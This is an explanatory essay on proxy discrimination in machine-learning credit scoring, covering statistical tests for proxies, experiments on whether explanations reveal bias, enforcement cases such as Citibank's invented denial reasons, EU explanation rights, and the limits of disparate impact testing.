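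Their main example used 1,000 German loans, 310 of them to women, and 55 inputs other than sex. Most of their models passed the test once sex was no longer an input, but a decision tree with slightly different training settings failed, with a p-value of 0.0216. If approval were unrelated to sex, a difference at least as large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

They flagged six of the tree's inputs: the length of the loan, credit history, purpose, savings, account status and whether the applicant had a telephone. The telephone input was only weakly related to either sex or default, so few people would have suspected it. Yet recording every applicant as having no telephone raised the p-value to 0.5195. The tree's chance of ranking a good borrower above a bad one fell only slightly, from 83.9 to 83.3 per cent.

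Removing an input and retraining the tree was less reliable. The difference between men and women remained significant after Hurlin and colleagues removed credit history, purpose or savings, because retraining tends to bring in other inputs that carry similar information. When they removed account status, the difference was no longer significant, but the accuracy figure fell to 67.3 per cent.

The German result is weak evidence by itself. The researchers tested the tree on the same loans it had learned from. A high p-value shows only that the test no longer detects a difference, which is not surprising with 310 women. Trying many values of many inputs also makes it likely that one will pass the test.

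They obtained a similar result with data on Taiwanese card customers, holding out 8,575 people for testing. A boosted model failed the test with a p-value of 0.0218. When everyone was given the same previous payment, the difference was no longer significant, and accuracy fell by only about 0.3 points on the same measure. This is stronger evidence that changing one input can sometimes be enough for a model to pass.

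Hurlin and colleagues explain that holding one input constant can stop a model from combining it with others to reconstruct sex. That should work for a small tree, where a single question may control a whole branch, or for an interaction between two inputs. It would do little about the eleven fields, because holding one of them constant would remove only 0.02 of the 0.22 that they together add to the gap between groups.

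### Searching for the combination

To find a proxy made of many weak signals, a lender has to test the inputs together. *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) does this by training boosted trees to predict a person's age or gender from all the other data. If the predictions are much better than chance, the data could support a proxy. This test could pick up the combined signal of the eleven fields, although each is weak alone.

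*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) proposes a method that finds individual inputs with significant "simple proxy capacity" and adjusts them to reduce it. According to the paper, practitioners like to rate inputs as low, medium or high risk, but it is unclear where to set the thresholds so that they work for different demographic groups. Any system that rated inputs one at a time would probably rate all eleven fields as low risk.

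Testing all the inputs together also has a weakness, because it shows what can be predicted from the data, not what the credit model uses. In the mortgage study by Fuster and colleagues, a model could identify Black and Hispanic borrowers fairly well, but race added little to the prediction of default. Similarly, Fagan notes that an input highly correlated with sex has no "proxy power" if it adds nothing to the model's predictions. He adds that reducing proxy power for one protected characteristic may increase it for another, so a lender may have to consider several at once. He suggests choosing the model with the lowest average proxy power.

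A lender could combine the two kinds of test by looking for inputs that matter both to a model that predicts the protected characteristic and to its credit model. It could then calculate how much those inputs, as a group, contributed to each denial. In the example, this would put the eleven fields at the top of the list, with a contribution of 1.10. But the lender would have found the proxy by studying all its applicants together, using data on their protected characteristics, before it sent anyone a notice.

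## Whether a reader can recognise a proxy in the reasons given

Suppose a model used short residence as a proxy for immigrant status, and the lender's notice to a rejected applicant lists "length of residence" as a reason. To recognise the proxy, the applicant would have to know that their length of residence counted against them, that short residence is a proxy for immigrant status, and how the lender treated comparable people. The notice contains only the first of these facts.

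Some applicants can see for themselves that a stated reason is linked to their group. Recent immigrants know why they have not been at their address for long, and may suspect that reason at once. But nobody can tell from their own phone contract that such contracts are more common in one group than another. Comparable cases are even harder to find. An immigrant would want to know what happened to applicants born in the country who had similar finances and an equally short residence. Few people see another applicant's result, although married couples sometimes do, as in the 2019 complaints about the Apple Card.

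The wording of a stated reason is weak evidence of a proxy. Suppose one lender in ten uses length of residence as a proxy for national origin, and the other nine use it only as a sign of stability. If both kinds of lender print "length of residence" in a fifth of their notices, someone who receives that reason should still estimate a one in ten chance that the lender uses it as a proxy. The phrase would help identify a proxy only if lenders that use one printed it more often, and a reader would need a great many notices to find out whether they do.

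The applicant also cannot confirm that the reason is true. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a company that explains its decisions remotely to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour and offers an innocent excuse. They prove that a company can make a discriminatory decision with one model, build a second, harmless model that gives the same answer for that person, and explain the second model instead. The explanation fits both the person's data and the decision, which is all the person can check. US law forbids this, but an applicant could not detect it from one letter.

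### An experiment with women's colleges

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether people notice a proxy when an explanation shows it to them. They asked 350 people recruited online to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time, with a model's prediction to help them. Each person judged two rounds of ten applicants. The profiles came from the lending site Prosper, but the researchers added an invented sex or college to each and arranged the data so that women repaid late more often. One version of the model used the applicant's sex, and the other used the college, with women's colleges acting as a proxy for sex. In every round, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women, an adverse impact ratio of 0.67.

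Some participants also saw an explanation in the form of a chart showing how far each input had pushed the prediction towards "complete" or "late". After the first round, the researchers told everyone that the model had favoured men. Some of those working with the college version also saw which colleges were associated with women. The rest got only a general warning about proxies, which used postcode and race as the example.

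The table gives the main changes. Its first two rows compare people who had the explanation with people who didn't, and the other rows compare the same people before and after the researchers told them about the bias. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| What the researchers added | Fairness rating (1 to 5) | People citing unfairness as a reason to disagree | Women accepted | Adverse impact ratio |
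|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, model uses sex | −0.89* | +33 points* | −13 points* | −0.13* |
| Explanation, model uses college | +0.11 | −3 points | −7 points* | −0.10* |
| Bias and college link, no explanation | −0.42* | +16 points* | +8 points | +0.06 |
| Bias only, with explanation (college) | −0.43* | +3 points | +7 points* | +0.10* |
| Bias and college link, with explanation | −0.66* | +22 points* | +10 points* | +0.16* |

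The explanation made people much more critical of the model that used sex. It had no such effect for the model that used colleges, although that model favoured men just as strongly and the chart showed women's colleges counting against applicants. People interpreted the college as a sign of something other than sex. One participant wrote of an applicant from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college". Another thought that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to tell from the charts whether the model was discriminating.

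The explanations also made people's decisions less fair with both models, because participants accepted fewer women. Goyal and colleagues suggest that an explanation can help people rationalise a biased prediction. When participants were also told about both the bias and the colleges, their decisions were about as fair as those of people who received neither the explanation nor the disclosures.

Every group heard about the bias before the second round, so practice, or the survey questions about fairness between the rounds, could account for part of the before-and-after change. Practice was probably not the main cause, though, because people who heard about the bias but had no explanation barely changed.

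Participants had several advantages over someone reading an adverse action notice. They could see the size and direction of each displayed input's effect, they saw ten decisions per round, and the proxy was a single familiar category with a strong link to sex. But they had nothing at stake, and a real graduate of a women's college would know what kind of college it was. A bank examiner might also do better than members of the public. However, disclosing the link between college and sex improved recognition most, and notices don't include such links. Lenders often lack the data to work them out.

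### Judging a model by its vocabulary

Obvious labels can mislead readers too. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Everyone received the same AI recommendations, which misclassified three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

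One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "research". A third saw highlighted words that predict gender, including pronouns and "husband" but also less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering". The two sets of words came from different models, and the researchers chose biographies on which both models agreed.

People rated the model with job-related words 3.53 out of 5 for fairness on average and the model with gendered words 2.54, although the two made identical recommendations. They also overrode the second model more often, by 4.5 percentage points according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary from the University of Texas. Their suspicion did not help them find the mistakes. Accuracy was 59.5 per cent with no explanation, 56.9 per cent with job-related words and 58.0 per cent with gendered words,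 and these differences could easily be due to chance.

The gendered words did make the errors more even. Without explanations, people mistook 41 per cent of the women professors for teachers but only 22 per cent of the men, a gap of about 19 points. Explanations with gendered words cut the gap to 9.7 points, because people misjudged fewer women but more men. Those with job-related words widened it. Participants who saw "she" or "husband" went against the stereotype whether or not the AI was right about the person, while those who saw "research" followed it.

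"Card balances too high" looks as relevant to a credit decision as "research" did in the biographies. If applicants read notices the way these participants read biographies, a list of relevant-looking reasons will reassure them even when the model treats two groups very differently. We can't tell from the experiment whether people would have noticed "dance" or "engineering" without the pronouns, because both were highlighted together.

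Giving readers more information does not necessarily help. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everybody else would pass. They showed its predictions for eight candidates to 83 people and asked them about fairness, using some questions from Goyal and colleagues. Some participants saw little more than each candidate's profile and the prediction. Others also saw accuracy figures, and a third group saw those figures plus charts of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was correct, but none of it revealed how the model worked.

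People in the third group agreed with the model 83 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent in the other two. Of the 28 people who saw the least, 12 reported a problem with race or gender, a higher proportion than in either other group. Nobody worked out the rule completely. The groups were small, and of the four fairness ratings only the one about race differed significantly between them. An accurate adverse action notice would also have had to name race in this case. The result is more relevant to material a lender might add around the reasons, such as a chart of the applicant's finances or a line about its model's accuracy.

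Information about groups looks more promising. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people made parole decisions with advice from an AI system, and explanations designed to highlight racial bias in that advice made their decisions fairer. However, the experiment did not establish that people became less inclined to defer to the AI, and racial bias seemed harder to suppress than bias by sex. Such explanations also require data on how the system treats each group, which a letter about one applicant does not contain.

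### A complaint that succeeded

In Finland, one man's request for reasons led to a finding of discrimination. In July 2015 the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused him credit for building materials he was trying to buy online. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes him as a Finnish speaker in his thirties from a sparsely populated rural area. He asked the company to justify its decision, and the case reached the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who asked the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal to investigate.

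The tribunal found that the company had not assessed the man's own creditworthiness. The Finnish news service MTV Uutiset reported that the company had instead used a statistical method based largely on characteristics the law protects, including sex, age and native language, along with place of residence. AlgorithmWatch reports that he would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal banned the practice in decision 216/2017 and backed the ban with a conditional fine of €100,000. The European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* dates the decision to 21 March 2018.

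His question started the process, but an ombudsman and a tribunal had to establish how the scoring worked. He could hardly have guessed it, since Finnish is the majority language and few men would expect a lender to mark them down for their sex. The Ombudsman said in a statement published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, that this was the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending, but that other lenders seemed to use similar scoring. Presumably many other people had been turned down in the same way without finding out.

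The case is also weak evidence that readers can recognise proxies, because most of these inputs were not proxies. The company scored sex, age and language directly, and Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* describes the finding as direct discrimination on several grounds at once. A notice that listed "sex" would have needed no interpretation. Place of residence is closer to a proxy. The Ombudsman warned, in a statement also reported by MTV Uutiset, that a lender's use of customers' home areas could allow indirect discrimination by ethnic origin. An applicant who read "place of residence" in a letter would have had to infer the link to ethnic origin without help.

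### What European applicants can ask for

Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman separately ordered Svea Ekonomi to tell a complainant the logic behind its automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them purely by automated means.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what the phrase covers. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached the result, it said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

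The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied, and that the company had to account for the difference between the two results. Sending her a formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must let people understand which of their data the company used and how. One suitable method might be to tell them how far different data would have changed the outcome.

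This goes further than an adverse action notice. A US lender need not say how length of residence counted, whereas a European applicant might learn that the same application would have succeeded after five years at the address. European applicants can also obtain the score, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. If the company says that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give that part to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The American duty is better in one respect, since lenders must send the reasons, or notice of the right to them, even to applicants who don't ask.

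Applicants do not learn under either system how an input is linked to a protected group. The European right could reveal that a lender had used all eleven weak fields in the earlier example, but the fields would look harmless unless someone knew to change them together. Changing one field would lower that applicant's chance of default only from 23.5 to 21.8 per cent, still far above the cutoff, whereas changing all eleven would get the loan approved.

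In the Austrian case, an expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula and the value it had assigned to the customer on each factor. The expert also wanted a list of other people's scores, calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's, so that she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice did not give her an automatic right to such a list. If an explanation would include other people's data, the company must again submit the information to a regulator or court, which weighs their privacy against the customer's right to know. The regulator or court could compare many applicants, which the customer could not do, but under the ruling it only has to decide what she may see, not look for discrimination.

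## What enforcement cases show about false and missing reasons

An enforcement agency can demand information an applicant never sees, such as the scoring formula, internal messages and the results of thousands of other applications. It can then compare what a lender did with what the lender told applicants. When the CFPB did this at Citibank, it found that staff had deliberately used a proxy and then made up other reasons for the denials.

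### Citibank's invented reasons

Citibank staff review some applications for its retailer-branded credit cards by hand. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023), from at least 2015 to 2021 these reviewers singled out people whose surnames ended in -ian or -yan, especially if they lived in or near Glendale, California. They used these details to identify applicants of Armenian origin, whom they suspected of planning to run up large charges and then leave the country or otherwise not pay. The reviewers refused many of these people, gave others worse terms, and asked some for extra proof of income or assets. Citibank took corrective action, which could affect pay, against reviewers who failed to refuse such applications.

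The lender still owed the refused applicants reasons. In 2016 one reviewer told a colleague that it had been a while since they had declined anyone for "possible credit abuse/YAN", and added, "gimme some reasons I can use". The colleague suggested several, and one second later the reviewer replied that the application had been declined for possible credit abuse. In 2018 another employee emailed a group manager to ask how to document the reasons, because "we can't tell [customers they are being declined] because they are in Glendale".

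The CFPB treated the false notices as a violation separate from the discrimination. In *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra on Press Call*, Chopra said applicants who fully met the bank's criteria had received fabricated reasons that made the denial look like their own fault.

Citibank agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. A spokesperson blamed a small number of employees who had been trying to stop an Armenian fraud ring in California, according to Financial Planning's *Citi will pay $26M to settle CFPB claims of bias*. But the CFPB said supervisors and trainers told staff not to mention the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines.

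To show that the messages reflected a wider pattern, the CFPB used regression analyses to compare refusal rates among otherwise similar applicants. People with the two surname endings were refused more often, especially near Glendale, and the differences were too large to plausibly be due to chance, though the order gives no figures. The CFPB could run this test without any record of applicants' national origin because it could identify the group by the same surnames the reviewers had used, whereas the data contain no such label for an emergent proxy.

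Citibank's reviewers were the kind of people the Senate committee had in mind in 1976. They knew the real reason for the denials and could not safely state it, but for at least seven years they wrote down other reasons instead of ending the practice. The duty to give reasons did have one of its hoped-for effects, because it made the employee who wrote the 2018 email see that "Glendale" could not go in a letter. But that employee asked how to word the notices, and the CFPB found that the practice continued even after staff had raised concerns about it.

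Citibank paid a $24.5 million penalty and set aside $1.4 million for the people it had refused. The order was to last at least five years and required a yearly statistical analysis of decisions made by hand. The CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) ended it on 16 October 2025, after less than two years, and waived any alleged failure to comply. The agency noted that Citibank had made the payments and had taken steps to prevent further violations. In April 2026, Senator Adam Schiff and other members of Congress asked the CFPB to explain why it had ended the order (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026).

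### Earnest's menu of reasons

A lender can give false reasons without trying to hide anything. In July 2025 Earnest, a student loan company, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over its lending practices. The state Attorney General's Office set out the terms in its *Assurance of Discontinuance*, an agreement filed in court in place of a lawsuit. Earnest denied the allegations and denied breaking any law.

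Earnest's first model for deciding who could refinance a student loan was a scorecard whose inputs and weights people had chosen. Until 13 September 2017, one input was the default rate of the applicant's college. The state alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in approvals and loan terms. It did not report a test of why the college's rate predicted default. The allegation is therefore of disparate impact, and the settlement does not establish whether the input was a proxy as Prince and Schwarcz define it.

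Earnest employees who refused an application by hand chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. The state alleged that various versions of the menu lacked some of the educational inputs, although Earnest's models scored the college's default rate, its rank and the type of degree. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another one. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. This model sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, and an employee then had to work out why the scoring model had refused the application, without any insight into the scoring model.

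With a scorecard, finding where an applicant lost points should have been easy. If the state is right, many of Earnest's errors arose later, when employees had to put the result into words. The FinRegLab experiment could not test that step.

The state did not say how many notices were wrong, or whether the college default rate was among the reasons missing from the menu while the scorecard was using it. It is therefore unclear whether any applicant would have learned of that input from an accurate notice. If so, a graduate of a mostly Black college might well have seen the connection with race.

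Several other allegations concern Earnest's internal checks. Its policy required that the compliance officer receive written confirmation that each new lending criterion met the company's fair lending rules, but the officer never received any. The company also never tested its models for disparate impact. It designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Such a model could in principle reproduce the effect of a disputed input through other data. The state objected to copying the earlier decisions but did not identify any proxy in the later model.

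Earnest agreed to stop using the college's default rate and rank, to test its models every year, and to adopt methods for checking each reason in every notice. It also agreed to adopt methods to ensure that it used interpretable models, which Regulation B does not require.

### Reasons that nobody had checked

The CFPB also examines lenders in routine supervision, and its examiners have looked at larger models than Earnest's scorecard. Its *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) summarises some of these examinations without naming the lenders. The agency refers to lenders in the plural to protect their identities, so each finding may concern only one company.

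Some of the car lenders' models had more than a thousand inputs. The examiners found that the lenders had not confirmed that their methods for choosing denial reasons gave accurate results, but did not report that any particular reason was false. They told the lenders to test those methods. The lenders changed their policies and sent in reports on their testing, which the CFPB was still reviewing in January 2025.

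The examiners also warned that the large number of inputs made it difficult to monitor whether any acted as proxies, "individually or in combination". Lenders had no process for adequately reviewing inputs before using them in a model. They kept some inputs that their own analysis had identified as most predictive of protected characteristics, without evidence of a clear business need. This is the closest description of an emergent proxy in these official records, but the examiners described a risk that lenders were not controlling and did not say they had found such a proxy.

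The examiners statistically analysed credit card lenders' decisions. They found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants and concluded that some of the scoring models contributed to the gaps. For most of the models they reviewed, they also identified alternatives that appeared to narrow the gaps while predicting about as well. The CFPB reported no findings about the card lenders' denial reasons.

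### A letter that named the factor

The notices came closest to working as intended in one of the earliest lawsuits under the Act. In 1978 a white woman named Cherry, who lived in a mostly non-white part of Atlanta, sued Amoco Oil for refusing her a petrol credit card. Amoco's letter gave three reasons: her level of income, her type of bank references, and "our previous credit experience in your immediate geographical area".

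Amoco admitted that the last phrase referred to her ZIP code. Its computer scored each applicant on 38 factors, and her area had the lowest possible rating. She would have got the card if she had lived in an area with a neutral rating and everything else had been the same.

In *Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co* (1979), Cherry argued that judging people by ZIP code in a city with segregated housing amounted to judging them by race. She also claimed that the other two reasons Amoco gave for denying her a card were false, misleading or too vague. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia let both claims go ahead. It held that a white applicant could sue over discrimination against Black people if the same rule had led to her own denial.

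In *Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co* (1980), the plaintiff lost at trial. Her expert had shown that Amoco refused credit to more people in ZIP codes with larger non-white populations. The court objected that this analysis tested all 38 of Amoco's factors together, when her complaint was about only one. It also objected that the expert had used the racial mix of residents, who might differ from the people who applied. The court acknowledged that better figures were hard to get, because the law generally stopped lenders from asking applicants their race.

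The court then looked at the map for itself and found no distinct racial pattern, partly because the population of the low-rated areas was 60 per cent white and 40 per cent Black. Even with those percentages, Black residents could still have been much more likely than white residents to live in a low-rated area. The court accepted that close to 70 per cent of Atlanta's Black residents lived in mostly non-white areas, all of which Amoco had rated low. If a quarter of all residents were Black, low-rated areas that were 40 per cent Black would have contained about 35 per cent of the city's white residents, so a low rating would have been twice as common among Black people. The court said that such a comparison could have made her case if it had covered only people with high enough incomes to qualify, but nobody had provided the data.

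The government did better, securing Amoco's agreement to pay $200,000 to settle charges of discrimination, according to the Federal Trade Commission's (1980) annual report for the year to September 1980. The Commission alleged that Amoco's use of ZIP codes had in effect discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants, and that its treatment of some kinds of income had discriminated against women. Amoco agreed to offer cards to qualified people it had previously refused. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the Record (2)* reported that 30,000 to 50,000 people might become eligible and that Amoco would stop using ZIP codes.

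Cherry's letter named the factor, and she recognised what it might stand for. This was unusually easy because one plainly described input had decided the outcome, and anyone in Atlanta could know that its neighbourhoods were segregated. An applicant denied on the basis of eleven weak fields about phone contracts and shopping would have neither advantage. Knowing which factor to challenge still did not give Cherry the evidence about other applicants that she needed to win.

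### How these cases come to light

Cherry's lawsuit is the only one of these cases in which a notice clearly pointed an applicant to the disputed input. Neither the Citibank order nor Chopra's remarks explain why the CFPB investigated, and neither the Earnest settlement nor the Massachusetts press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), explains why the state investigated Earnest. Either investigation could have started with a complaint about a notice, a tip from an employee, or something else.

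Citibank customers filed a proposed class action on 10 November 2023, two days after the CFPB issued its order, according to Daily Journal's *Citibank's arbitration clause challenged in Armenian bias case*. The Los Angeles Times' *Citibank discriminated against customers with Armenian names, lawsuit alleges* (2023) covers a second class action. A lawyer told the newspaper that some businesspeople had been unable to get a straight answer from the bank about their frozen loan funds. Both suits followed the CFPB's findings, but their timing does not show what customers had suspected before.

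The Justice Department worried early on that complaints were a poor way to find violations. Its *Attorney General's Report to Congress* (1980) counted complaints or other information about 135 lenders in 1979, compared with 124 complaints the year before. Other agencies were reporting enough violations to suggest that many lenders were breaking the law, but the department wrote that "we are not learning of them". It was looking for other ways to choose which lenders to investigate, including private studies and data from state governments. Lenders had been required to give applicants reasons for only a few years by then, so this is weak evidence about how well notices work today.

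Enforcement cases are a biased sample. A lender that drops an input because it would look bad in a denial letter leaves no case behind, so the record cannot show how often the duty to give reasons deters discrimination. The record also omits lenders that nobody caught. People applied Citibank's proxy by hand and chose the disputed inputs at Earnest and Amoco. None of these cases concerned a proxy that a model had formed in training. Such proxies may be rare in lending, or applicants and agencies may have been unable to find them.

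### Suing over the notice itself

A notice that fails to expose a proxy may still help an enforcer, because sending false reasons is illegal whether or not the lender discriminated. The best example dates from May 1979, when the government sued the retailer Montgomery Ward over its notices. According to the Department of Justice, the complaint alleged that the company gave inaccurate and misleading reasons, cited factors it had not considered, and left out characteristics it had evaluated. The department's summary mentions no charge of discrimination, but in the settlement Montgomery Ward agreed to stop using ZIP codes or similar geographic factors, to send proper notices, and to pay $175,000.

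Other suits that year combined claims of discrimination with claims about notices. The department accused Citizens Bank and Trust Company, in Kentucky, of discriminating by sex and marital status and of not sending the required notices. It accused Beneficial Corporation, a large lender, of discriminating against older people and by marital status, and made a similar complaint about notices.

A false notice is easier to prove than proxy discrimination. The enforcer must compare the letter with the factors the lender actually considered, and can do so for a single applicant. It does not need data on anyone's race, which Cherry lacked, or a statistical comparison between groups. A false-notice claim also does not depend on disparate impact law, so the 2026 changes to that part of Regulation B do not affect it.

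The duty to give reasons can also create evidence of discrimination. Citibank's supervisors told staff not to put the practice in writing, but the bank had to give a written reason for every refusal, and staff who did not have one asked their colleagues. Some of the most damaging messages in the CFPB's order exist only because of this requirement.

These advantages disappear when the reasons are true. The lender in the example of the eleven weak fields gave an accurate notice, so an enforcer would have to argue that the fields together were a principal reason. Where a false reason hides a single input, the lender might correct its notices and keep using that input. Montgomery Ward and Earnest both gave up inputs in settlements, which do not show that a court would have ordered them to do so because their notices were wrong.

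The claim also helps only if someone is willing to bring it. The CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on notices and ended the Citibank order early, which leaves more of the enforcement to states and private lawsuits. Applicants can sue over false reasons, as Cherry tried to do, but they first have to find out that the reasons are false.

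## What disparate impact testing can and cannot detect

A disparate impact test compares a lender's decisions across groups of applicants, rather than examining the lender's explanations. A proxy made of many weak signals can therefore affect the result even if nobody knows it exists.

Disparate impact testing follows the steps of a lawsuit. First, someone shows that a neutral-looking model disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender may then answer that the model meets a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The lender can still be liable if a different model would have met that need with a smaller gap between groups. In court, the person suing usually has to prove the gap and produce the alternative, while a lender that tests its own model carries out all three steps itself. The 2026 changes to Regulation B affect who must run the test but not how it works.

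### Estimating applicants' race

Outside mortgage and small business lending, lenders seldom have data on applicants' race, so they and bank examiners typically estimate it. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses Bayes' rule to combine census data on surnames and places:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ the sum of that product over all races

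Suppose 40 per cent of people with an applicant's surname are Black, and the applicant's district is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 other Americans. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its rate in the district gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black people and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for everyone else. The estimated chance that the applicant is Black is therefore 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 0.6), or 67 per cent.

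The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. FinRegLab reports that some people in the field find BISG less reliable for certain groups and think it may get worse as patterns of residence, marriage and naming change. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) reports that BISG estimates supported a federal case that cost a major car lender $98 million. The case was controversial, partly because other researchers had found that the method overstated gaps.

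### Comparing approval rates

If a lender approves 60 per cent of group A and 42 per cent of group B, the adverse impact ratio is 42 ÷ 60 = 0.70. Under a rule of thumb from employment law, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, is a warning sign. FinRegLab notes that the rule has no formal standing in lending, so lenders set their own thresholds for investigating further.

The ratio depends on how strict the lender is. With a looser cutoff, the same model might approve 96 per cent of group A and 90 per cent of group B. The ratio would then be 0.94, which would raise little concern, although the lender would refuse people in group B two and a half times as often as those in group A. A tester can avoid this problem by also comparing the groups' average scores, which do not depend on the cutoff.

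### When the race estimates are wrong

If a lender approves 60 per cent of group A and 42 per cent of group B, its true ratio is 0.70. If the groups are the same size, the tester labels 80 per cent of each correctly, and the mistakes are unrelated to who gets a loan, then the people labelled A are 80 per cent A and 20 per cent B. Their approval rate is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 42 = 56.4 per cent. The rate for people labelled B is 0.8 × 42 + 0.2 × 60 = 45.6 per cent. The measured ratio is 0.81, so the lender passes the four-fifths rule.

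In practice, errors in guessing race from addresses are related to who gets a loan, because addresses indicate wealth as well as race. Chen and colleagues imagine a rich neighbourhood with 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one with the numbers reversed. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B. A tester who assigns each person to their neighbourhood's majority group will measure 100 per cent for A and zero for B. Although the labels are right 70 per cent of the time in both groups, the errors more than double the gap instead of shrinking it.

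Chen and colleagues estimated race for about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 and checked the results against applicants' recorded race. They used location alone because the public data contained no surnames. Assigning applicants to groups from these estimates overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. Requiring more certainty before assigning anyone increased the overstatement, and a 90 per cent threshold also excluded 63 per cent of applicants from the comparison.

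A tester can instead count each person fractionally, so that someone with a 67 per cent chance of being Black counts as 0.67 of a Black applicant. This method gives exactly the right answer in the two-neighbourhood example. It works when people with the same name and address fare equally well whatever their race. In the mortgage data they did not, and the method understated the gaps.

The true gap lay between the two estimates in that case, but this will not always happen. In the 60 and 42 per cent example, fractional counting would give a ratio of 0.88, even further from the true ratio than 0.81.

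*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that testers generally cannot determine a gap from this kind of information alone. Suppose the lender in the same two neighbourhoods instead approves 73 people in the rich one and 27 in the poor one. If the approvals went to group B wherever possible, the lender approved 43 per cent of A and 57 per cent of B. If they went to group A wherever possible, it approved 97 per cent of A and 3 per cent of B. The tester's data fit both. The extremes are implausible, and surnames and finer location data would narrow the range, but a ratio just above or below 0.80 is weak evidence when the tester has estimated everyone's race.

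### Whether a business need justifies the gap

Lenders usually pass this part of the test easily. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) describes wide agreement that decisions based on an empirical prediction of creditworthiness are likely to meet it. Kumar and colleagues also find the official interpretations fairly generous.

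A proxy can easily meet this standard because it helps to predict default. In the earlier example of eleven weak fields, 8 per cent of group A and 12 per cent of group B defaulted, and the fields predicted default only by revealing people's group. The model approved about half of all applicants, and 9 per cent of those would default, compared with 10 per cent if the lender had picked the same number at random. The lender can therefore truthfully say that the fields reduce its losses.

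### What a gap reveals about a proxy

The effect of the eleven fields would be easy to see in the approval rates. The model approves about 75 per cent of group A and 25 per cent of group B, a ratio of 0.33. A tester can find this disparity without a list of suspicious inputs or access to the model's code. This is the main advantage of testing outcomes over reading notices, because an accurate notice to a rejected applicant could omit all eleven fields.

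But another lender could have a ratio of 0.33 without using any proxy, if its applicants from group B had much heavier debts. Kumar and colleagues explain that this is why higher courts generally expect a comparison of qualified applicants, and why federal agencies prefer statistics that control for creditworthiness. The tester then has to decide what to control for. If short residence is a proxy for national origin and the tester controls for it as a legitimate measure of risk, the test will miss the gap that the proxy caused.

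Comparing only people who would have repaid avoids that choice. It would still detect the eleven fields, since the model refuses good borrowers in group B three times as often as those in group A. But lenders observe repayment only for people they lend to, and it can take years. An imperfect model that doesn't discriminate by proxy can also produce unequal error rates when one group is riskier on average.

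Some lenders use a more informative check, according to FinRegLab. They test whether an input closely correlated with a protected characteristic still predicts default within each group. Income should, but the eleven fields would not, since everyone in group B has a 12 per cent chance of default whatever their fields show. This check would identify the proxy if the lender applied it to all eleven fields at once. But the lender would have to think of testing them together, and errors in its race estimates would make the result less clear. People wrongly labelled B would default less often than actual members of B, and the fields would help to identify them, so the fields would seem to predict default somewhat within the group.

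A model can also use a proxy without producing a gap in approval rates between groups. The proxy might lower group B's approval rate by ten percentage points while another input, such as a record of paying rent on time, happens to raise it by ten. Two applicants from group B with identical finances could still get different decisions because one looked more typical of the group.

Averages can also hide harm to part of a group. Suppose a lender approves 60 per cent of white applicants, 66 per cent of US-born Hispanic applicants and 42 per cent of Hispanic immigrants. If half the Hispanic applicants are immigrants, the overall Hispanic approval rate is 54 per cent, or 0.90 times the white rate. The immigrants' rate is 0.70 times the white rate, but a test that relies on surnames and addresses may not be able to distinguish them from US-born Hispanic applicants.

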